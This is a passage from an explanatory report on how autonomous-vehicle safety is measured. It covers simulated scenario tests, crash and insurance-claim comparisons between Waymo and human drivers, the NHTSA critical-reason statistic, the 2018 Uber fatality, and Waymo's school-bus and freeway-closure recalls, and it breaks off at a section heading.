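Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this at the University of Michigan in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, using Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software popular with researchers. Their main results come from simulation, not a test track. They gave the software the true position of every road user, so they tested how well it predicted and planned, but not how well it detected them.

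Autoware passed six of the 14 set scenes. The researchers varied each scene, ran every variation three times and failed the software on a scene if it collided even once. The table shows some of the results.

| Scene | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 0% | Pass |
| Vehicle cutting in | 0% | Pass |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 2.6% | Fail |
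| Another vehicle joining a roundabout | 45.9% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 71.2% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crossing | 78.8% | Fail |

Autoware avoided the pedestrian in all 150 runs at a crossing but hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs elsewhere. Someone who had watched it only at crossings could have become far too confident in it. These results aren't estimates of how often it would crash on real streets, because the researchers added cases that demanded unusually hard braking. They also didn't test human drivers in the same scenes, so a score of six out of 14 doesn't show how a person would have done.

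To estimate a crash rate, Liu and colleagues sent Autoware on about 3,500 simulated laps of a small town. Ordinary traffic would have produced too few dangerous moments, so they made the surrounding drivers misbehave more often and then corrected for it. Each crash counts with a weight of

w = probability of those events in ordinary traffic / probability in the test.

If the test makes a driver run a red light 1,000 times as often as usual, a crash that results counts as one thousandth of a crash. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the test distance gives the estimated crash rate in ordinary traffic.

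The result was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of 3 per million miles that the researchers took from Michigan crash records. Those records omit unreported minor bumps, while the simulator counts every collision, but this could explain only a small part of the gap. The estimate also depends on whether the simulated traffic is realistic. The simulated drivers crashed with one another 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure, but that doesn't establish that real drivers would behave as they do around an automated car.

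Some of the crashes had a clear cause. When Autoware had the right of way on a roundabout, it didn't brake for a driver who was plainly about to pull out until the other car was in its path. It also stopped at a green light for a car that was facing a red one, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. It made both errors even though it had the exact position of every vehicle. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate isn't evidence about them.

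The physical tests were only a demonstration. A Tesla Model 3 running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road, five times each, and passed all ten tests. Even if the tests were independent, a car that fails a quarter of such tests would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

Liu and colleagues chose the 14 scenes from an existing library and say that limited resources kept the number small. The scenes represent types of crash that make up 63.3% of those reported in the surrounding county, but the tests assumed daylight, fair weather and speed limits of 30 mph, so they don't cover a van on a wet street at dusk. A developer who knew the scenes in advance could also tune its software to pass, which is harder when the traffic changes on every lap. Waymo's researchers had less freedom to pick favourable scenes because they began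 with every fatal crash in one city over ten years, but they still decided which roads to exclude and how quickly NIEON would respond.

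## Crash and insurance records of people and driverless cars

Crash records include dangers that nobody thought to put in a test scene. But crash rates measure the whole driver, not just perception. A car may crash rarely because it has a good detector, a cautious planner or considerate drivers around it, and the rate doesn't show which. It also leaves out traffic violations that don't lead to a crash.

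Researchers get data on people's crashes and driverless cars' crashes from different reporting systems. A fair comparison has to cover the same kinds of crashes, roads and vehicles in the same places. Some of these choices hardly affect the result, but others can reverse it.

### Which crashes to count

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

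In *Rise of the machines*, the institute's researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this difference by reading the companies' descriptions of each crash. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, events on private property, events in which a person was driving and events that weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police had the car carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577.

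The "yes" and "maybe" groups together included 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

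The table shows how other choices would change this result.

| Choice | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count "yes" and "maybe" crashes, as the researchers did | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Count every reported crash of Waymo's driverless cars | 7.45 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| Count only "yes" crashes | 0.50 | 4.06 | 88% lower |
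| Count a human crash once, however many vehicles it involves | 1.28 | 2.26 | 43% lower |
| Include freeways for human drivers | 1.28 | 3.12 | 59% lower |

Counting every contact makes Waymo's cars look much worse than people, but only because nobody records people's equivalent scrapes. Counting each human crash once is also unfair to Waymo, because the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The freeway row assumes that 40% of human miles are on freeways, where 22% of the crashes happened. On that assumption, people crash less often per mile on freeways than on other roads. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in those years, so the researchers were right to exclude freeway driving. Vehicle type matters less, because passenger vehicles account for over 90% of the human mileage and lorries and buses make up the rest.

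Reading descriptions requires judgment, so Teoh and colleagues checked their answers against mentions of the police in the reports. They found mentions for 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes, and concluded that their method probably counted more crashes than the police would have recorded. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes involving the police, more than the 159 they counted. Officers may have attended some minor crashes only because a driverless car was involved. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same proportions, about 83 of them involved the police. Counting those would make Waymo's rate 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

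Tow records can overstate the severity of driverless cars' crashes, because companies tow a car that can't resume automated driving even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 after which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

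### Which streets to compare

The table gives the crashes and miles behind the institute's results for each city, some of which were mentioned earlier.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
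| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin's two crashes are too few to support a conclusion. Allowing for chance, the reduction in San Francisco could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than human drivers did, but this hardly affects the overall reduction, which is 67% when each area's human rate is weighted by Waymo's miles there.

For injury crashes alone, the areas look more alike, with reductions of 81% in Phoenix, 76% in San Francisco and 77% in Los Angeles, but these figures are based on only seven, five and two Waymo crashes. Part of the Phoenix result for all crashes may come from Arizona's reporting rules, since police there record crashes with as little as $300 of damage.

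Waymo's own analysis shows a much larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%. Most of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. Waymo divides the number of police-reported injury crashes by 0.68 because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. The table compares Waymo's benchmark without this correction to the rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated.

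| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's benchmark without the correction | Waymo's published benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 | 6.71 |

The two sources nearly agree on Phoenix and Los Angeles, although they cover different years. For San Francisco, Waymo's figure is more than three times the other. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city. Waymo uses county records and gives more weight to the parts of a county where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense districts where people crash more often per mile.

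Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since a driver in central San Francisco should be compared with others there. But the company's overall result depends heavily on its San Francisco benchmark, which accounts for more than half of the injury crashes it expects of human drivers. If Waymo instead used the institute's figure of 1.27 for San Francisco, corrected to 1.87 for under-reporting, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 71%.

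The under-reporting correction also favours Waymo. Without it, the overall reduction would be 74%, using Waymo's own San Francisco benchmark. Some correction is necessary because Waymo must report any alleged injury, including those never reported to the police. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between places. The company makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

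### Waymo's record by type of crash

Waymo's researchers have published this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, updating it as the mileage has grown. The first version, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered 7.1 million miles to October 2023. By Jang's account, it found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

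Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and use the same general method. They show 82% fewer crashes with any injury than expected of human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes, in addition to the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes discussed earlier. An earlier edition also showed an 82% reduction, when the difference was 544 crashes. The table shows some of the crash types.

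| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the car behind probably caused most of them. Teoh and colleagues counted 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, and the other vehicle ran into the Waymo in 13 of them. They judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the company's 64 driverless crashes.

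The pedestrian row is the most relevant to the child beside the van. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 97%, so luck doesn't explain it. But the result depends on Waymo's benchmark, and the independent study can't confirm it because Teoh and colleagues counted only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. They estimated Waymo's cyclist crash rate at 19% above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate.

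Airbag deployments provide a check on the injury figures because they leave less room for interpretation. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Its cars were in 34 such crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and about 46 in the later 200 million, or 0.23 per million. The drop is too large for chance alone to explain, but it may partly reflect new cities or changes in how Waymo selects crashes, as well as better driving.

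Better perception probably can't explain all of these reductions. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, driver error is the final failure in more than nine in ten crashes, but automated cars would avoid only about a third of those errors just by perceiving more accurately and never becoming incapacitated. Waymo's reductions are much larger than a third. Its cars are designed to obey speed limits, for example, which would prevent some crashes even without better perception.

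### Insurance claims

Crash reports don't establish who was responsible. Liability claims are better evidence of responsibility, because they are made against one driver's insurer for harm to somebody else. If another car runs into a stationary Waymo, the claim will usually go to the other driver's insurer.

In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, using a benchmark adjusted for the postcodes where Waymo's cars drove. Jang reports the results in his earlier paper on insurance prices. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, there were nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, which were 88% and 92% below the rates for the overall driving population.

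The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims. Two bodily-injury claims are compatible with a reduction of about 71% to 99%, based on the exact interval method used for crash counts. Injury claims can arrive months or years after a crash, so the count for a recent period may rise.

This study also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, because driverless taxis are new, whereas the average driver may have an older car without automatic emergency braking. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than the drivers of these newer cars. These figures imply that those drivers had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the overall population, so having newer cars explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

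Insurance claims are also an imperfect record of crashes. People sometimes pay for minor damage themselves to keep their premiums down, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. They may also be more willing to claim against a large company, which would make Waymo look worse. Both effects would lead the study to understate Waymo's advantage.

### Comparisons that need no mileage

Few companies publish their driverless mileage, so some researchers compare the crashes themselves instead of crash rates per mile. In 2024 Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding published a matched comparison of 2,100 crashes involving automated cars and 35,113 involving human-driven cars. According to Jang, automated cars were less likely to crash in most of the matched situations. But they were 5.25 times as likely to crash as human-driven cars at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely in turns.

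The result at dusk is troubling for anyone who has to rely on a machine near the van, but differences in when people and automated cars drive could produce a similar ratio. Suppose people did 5% of their driving at dawn and dusk and automated cars did 20%. Even if both were equally safe at every hour, the odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk would be 4.75 times as high for the automated cars. Without mileage by time of day, matching crashes on other conditions can't rule this out.

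Abdel-Aty and Ding also combined automated driving systems with driver assistance, so their result doesn't measure driverless cars alone. Neither their study nor the larger ones give a crash rate per mile at dusk. Teoh and colleagues grouped dawn and dusk with daylight, and Waymo can't adjust its benchmark for the time of day because it lacks data on how many miles people drive at each hour.

Jang asked instead whether automated cars have the same mix of crashes as people. Suppose people have 100 crashes, 20 of which happen when one vehicle turns across another's path. A fleet with half as many crashes of every kind would have 10 of these among 50, still a share of 20%. The share would fall only if the fleet cut these crashes by a larger proportion than the rest.

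A researcher used a language model to classify driverless-car companies' written descriptions of crashes and compared them with a national sample of police-reported crashes. From 2021 to 2024, the share of driverless cars' crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the share for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56% of the human share. The ranges come from using different definitions of a crash serious enough to count.

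The language model's classifications contain errors, as they matched the companies' coded data only 74% of the time. The model put too many crashes in the single-vehicle group, so correcting these errors would strengthen the finding for that group. Jang couldn't check the turning crashes in the same way. Missed turning crashes could account for the whole difference only if the model had missed more than half of them, but in one of his additional checks the difference could have disappeared.

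The turning result seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's. Jang doesn't try to reconcile the two, because Abdel-Aty and Ding's study included driver assistance and all kinds of turns. Both results could be true if a fleet's cars rarely collide with oncoming traffic but other vehicles still hit them while they are turning.

Jang also compared how often a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead with how often the vehicle behind hit the driverless car. When two people have a rear-end crash, one hits and the other is hit, so the ratio across all human drivers is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12, or about one to eight. Leaving out Waymo gave a similar ratio of 0.14, but with an interval of 0 to 0.45 because the other companies had few of these crashes.

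Needless braking probably doesn't explain Waymo's low ratio. A car that often braked for no reason would also have a low ratio, because more vehicles would run into it, but it would be hit from behind more often per mile than cars driven by people. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

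### Company data, empty cars and average drivers

Waymo's employees wrote its crash studies and helped write the Swiss Re study, so the company helped choose the benchmarks against which it looks safe. Waymo replies that it is legally required to report crashes, that the journal's reviewers examined its methods, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues also got a favourable result using their own method.

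Their study still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of crashes. A small error in the mileage would matter little, because Waymo would have to overstate it more than threefold to cancel the whole advantage. The descriptions are a greater concern. In Jang's data, the point of contact indicated that the automated car did the hitting in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only seven that way from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact data for his rear-end result.

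Another objection to the injury figures is that driverless cars are often empty, whereas a car with a human driver always contains someone who can be hurt. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang measured the effect in crashes that caused at least a minor visible injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes when the car was driverless and 66% when a person was driving. Among the driverless cars, the figure was 14% for empty cars and 44% for occupied ones. Comparing only the occupied driverless cars with human-driven cars narrows the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap.

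That 42% applies to the share of crashes that injure someone, so it can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile. The institute's data allow a rough estimate of how much the empty cars affect a crash rate. Fifteen of the 33 crashes with occupied Waymo cars caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with six of the 31 with empty cars. If the empty cars had carried people and had the same proportion of these crashes as the occupied cars, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Waymo's rate would then be 66% lower than the human rate instead of 75%.

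Waymo points out that its injury counts include people outside its cars, and that an airbag deploys whether or not the car is empty. It reports 95% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in its own car. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note, unless driverless taxis add a lot of traffic. At an 82% lower injury crash rate, driverless taxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But trips that replace walking or a bus ride add traffic without replacing any human driving.

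Slow streets may also explain part of the result. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with about 10% of human drivers' crashes for which the police recorded a limit. Waymo's benchmark partly corrects for this by concentrating on the districts where its cars drive, but the cars may still take quieter streets within a district. A safer route benefits a passenger as much as better driving does, but it is little evidence of how the car would judge a shape beside a van.

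Waymo's comparison includes almost no driving in snow, because none of its main cities gets much. The human benchmark comes from the same places, so the comparison is fair, but it provides no evidence about snowy roads. It doesn't cover freeways either. The institute's data includes little about rain, since only two of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on a wet road. Twenty-six of the Waymo crashes (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, so the higher share doesn't show that they are worse in the dark.

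The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change the number of crashes, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. As a rough limit, if impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all human crashes while covering almost none of the miles, the other drivers' rate would be 2.03 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 1.28 would still be 37% lower. Waymo's lower rate therefore doesn't depend entirely on including impaired and distracted drivers in the comparison, but the gap is much smaller with careful drivers than with the average driver.

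None of these studies can show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. Based on the institute's data, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles, so the fact that Waymo had none is weak evidence. The record to June 2026 is much longer but still too short, for the reasons explained earlier.

### Operators other than Waymo

Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped its driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought people would or might report. Human drivers, at 4.06 crashes per million miles, would have that many in about 10 million miles. Cruise's rate was lower than the human rate only if its cars drove further than that. In San Francisco, where Cruise had most of its crashes, the human rate was lower, so its cars would have needed to drive even further to match it.

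California's taxi regulator collected some of the missing mileage. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) used it to compare Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco, and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile. Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million, but the comparison is still enough to show that Waymo's results don't establish the safety of driverless cars in general.

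Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, had 10 crashes of the kind that human drivers would or might report. In almost all the crashes it reported, someone was in the car to supervise, so the count is weak evidence of how its cars perform alone. IIHS says companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage, which makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. That applies to Tesla's driverless taxis too. Figures from privately owned Teslas can't be used instead, because a person supervises those cars.

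NHTSA's reports cover only American roads, so they provide no evidence about driverless taxis in China, such as those of Baidu and Pony.ai. Comparing those taxis with human drivers would require the companies' driverless mileage, a full list of their crashes, and police or insurance records of human drivers in the same districts. The total distance a company has driven isn't enough, and crash rates for human drivers in Phoenix would be of little use for judging driverless taxis in Wuhan.

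In the United States, Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised miles. They also want each crash to have a single record with standard codes for damage and injury, because three people can't keep reading every description as fleets grow. NHTSA has already raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, which should make its crash reports more comparable with police reports. But a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could come from the new rule instead of safer driving.

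## What investigations of individual crashes and violations show

Investigators use physical evidence, video and recorded data from individual cases to find out why a driver crashed or made a dangerous mistake without crashing.

### The claim that people cause 94% of crashes

People often claim that human error causes 94% of crashes, and some infer that driverless cars could prevent nearly all of them. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarises the US survey that produced this figure. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers went to the scenes of 6,949 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. A nationally representative sample of 5,470 of these stands for about 2.2 million crashes.

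For each crash, the researchers normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. It was often the last in a chain of failures. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings, such as a slippery road, in another 2%. In the rest it was unknown. The table breaks down the crashes they assigned to drivers.

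| Type of error | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Inattention, distraction, failing to look properly | 41% |
| Decision | Driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging a gap | 33% |
| Performance | Overcorrecting, poor steering | 11% |
| Non-performance | Falling asleep | 7% |
| Other | | 8% |

NHTSA warns that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Suppose a driver glances at the radio while passing the van at 50 km/h in the rain, and hits a child who steps out. A researcher might record inattention as the critical reason. But a lower speed, better street lighting or a ban on parking there could also have prevented the collision, and the 94% figure would not reflect any of these. The researchers also inspected vehicles mainly from the outside, so they may have missed some mechanical faults.

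A driver controls the car until the impact, so in most crashes the last failure will be something the driver did or didn't do. If machines did all the driving, the same method would assign most crashes to machines, even if crashes were rare. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show how often people make mistakes per mile, or that a machine would make fewer.

Recognition errors were the critical reason in about 39% of all the crashes, but better perception might not have prevented that many. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) searched the same survey for every driver error that contributed to each crash. Perception errors alone accounted for 23% of crashes, and drink, drugs, illness or sleep for another 10%. Together these figures give the IIHS estimate mentioned earlier, that better perception and freedom from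 incapacitation would prevent about a third of crashes. Planning and decision errors, such as speeding, contributed to about 40%.

The estimate assumes that every vehicle is automated, that sensors work perfectly and that nothing malfunctions. It also counts some blocked views as perception errors, although an obstacle such as a van would block a machine's view too. The estimate is cautious about crashes in which the driver was both speeding and distracted. It assumes that better perception wouldn't have prevented them, although seeing the hazard earlier might have. The figure of a third applies only to machines that take the same risks as people.

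### A pedestrian the software never recognised

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, with an employee at the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's final report shows what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
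|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

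The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 m away, so the system would have passed a test of detection alone. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to predict her path, it predicted that she would travel along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

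A correct prediction would have left time to stop. The car was still about 48 m away 2.6 seconds before the impact, and it needed about 42 m to stop, even with the software limiting its braking to 7 m/s² and restricting how quickly the braking could build up.

When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within the software's braking limits. Uber had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the employee took over, because the company feared false alarms. The car covered nearly 19 m in that second. The software was also designed not to brake hard if this would make a collision less severe but not prevent it, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

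Uber had in effect accepted that its software would miss more hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on the employee to catch the ones it missed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

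Uber's cars had already driven that test route about 50,000 times, but few of those trips can have included a person crossing in the dark, so the record was weak evidence of how the cars would respond to one. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Because the crash involved an early test system, it is poor evidence of how well current software detects people, but it does show that a car can detect someone in good time and still fail to judge where they are going.

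### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children hidden by the bus may be crossing in front of it.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid obstructing buses, but a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Like Uber's software, Waymo's had detected the right object but wrongly predicted what would happen next.

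NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, close to where children were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month and installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district said that Waymo refused, and that the company received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin on 1 December. Atlanta's schools knew of six cases.

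Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, though the cars already had the new software. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had counted 20, so the fault may not explain them all.

When CBS News asked about the investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record, including a fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That record is a good reason to keep driverless cars on the road, but it isn't a reason to reject the school district's request, which was for a pause only at certain hours. A fleet can prevent many injuries overall and still be unsafe around school buses, and its operator can address that danger while keeping most of the safety benefit.

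NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the same kind of violation, which happened for a different reason on 12 January 2026. Just before 8 a.m., a bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and none hit anyone.

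In this case the software was right to stop when it was unsure, but the car moved off after a remote assistant gave it one wrong answer. If Waymo had required the car to wait until its own cameras also showed the stop arms folded away, the error would probably have caused only a delay. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, and one wrong answer can't show how often remote assistants make mistakes.

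In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet. The update didn't end the problem, but it may still have made violations much rarer, because the later violations accumulated over nearly a year, whereas the fault had affected most of the fleet for only about two months before the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

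Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the violations are a problem whether or not the behaviour was new. If Waymo's cars had always illegally passed school buses, the company had failed to notice or act. If the behaviour was new, the company's earlier miles had been driven by different software and did not reveal it. Waymo's recall report supports the view that the behaviour was new, at least for the 12 citations.

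### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

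Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software helped the cars recognize construction zones better, gave the zones higher priority and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, four days before the last vehicles received the update.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US 101 south of San Francisco, and that the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding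 that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made since May. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

After the ban, Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times since 1 October. Three of the entries were on 9 November, three days after the company restricted where its cars could drive in order to avoid closures. Waymo is recalling about 4,500 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported on 20 November that the company was still working on the remedy. A separate recall, for which Waymo had already updated the software, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which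 a car obeyed an officer's signal before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

Nobody was hurt in the 11 freeway incidents, and Waymo reported no collisions, but this is weak reassurance. Even if the incidents were independent, they would rule out only a collision risk above about one in four per entry. Some happened in similar circumstances, so the evidence is weaker than that. A regulator who waited for crash statistics would act only after a road worker had been hit.

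The journalist Andrew Hawkins said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that most human drivers would have had no trouble in situations like these. That seems right for a row of cones, although drunk and distracted people drive into roadworks too. He also pointed out that remote assistance may come too late at freeway speeds. If an assistant took five seconds to reply, a car at 70 mph would travel more than 150 m. A car can wait for advice beside a school bus, but stopping to wait in a freeway lane is itself dangerous.

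Five Waymo cars made the same mistake on one day in April, and seven made it on one day in May, because they shared their software and met the same closures. People can also make the same mistake, as the five drivers who passed the Austin bus did, but correcting one driver doesn't correct the others. Waymo can withdraw all its cars from the freeway within a day, and it can repair them all at once if its engineers have found the whole fault.

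A repair may fix only part of the problem, because it usually addresses the cause that explains the cases already seen. In April the cars ignored ramp signs, and in May they drove between cones. In the school bus violations, the first known cause was a faulty prediction, and a later violation followed a wrong answer from a person. A driver who enters closed lanes may have several weaknesses that look the same from outside. Engineers can confirm that a car now handles the recorded scenes, but to show that it has stopped entering closed lanes, they also need to test it on closures they didn't use to design the repair.

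### Who hit whom in 78 crashes

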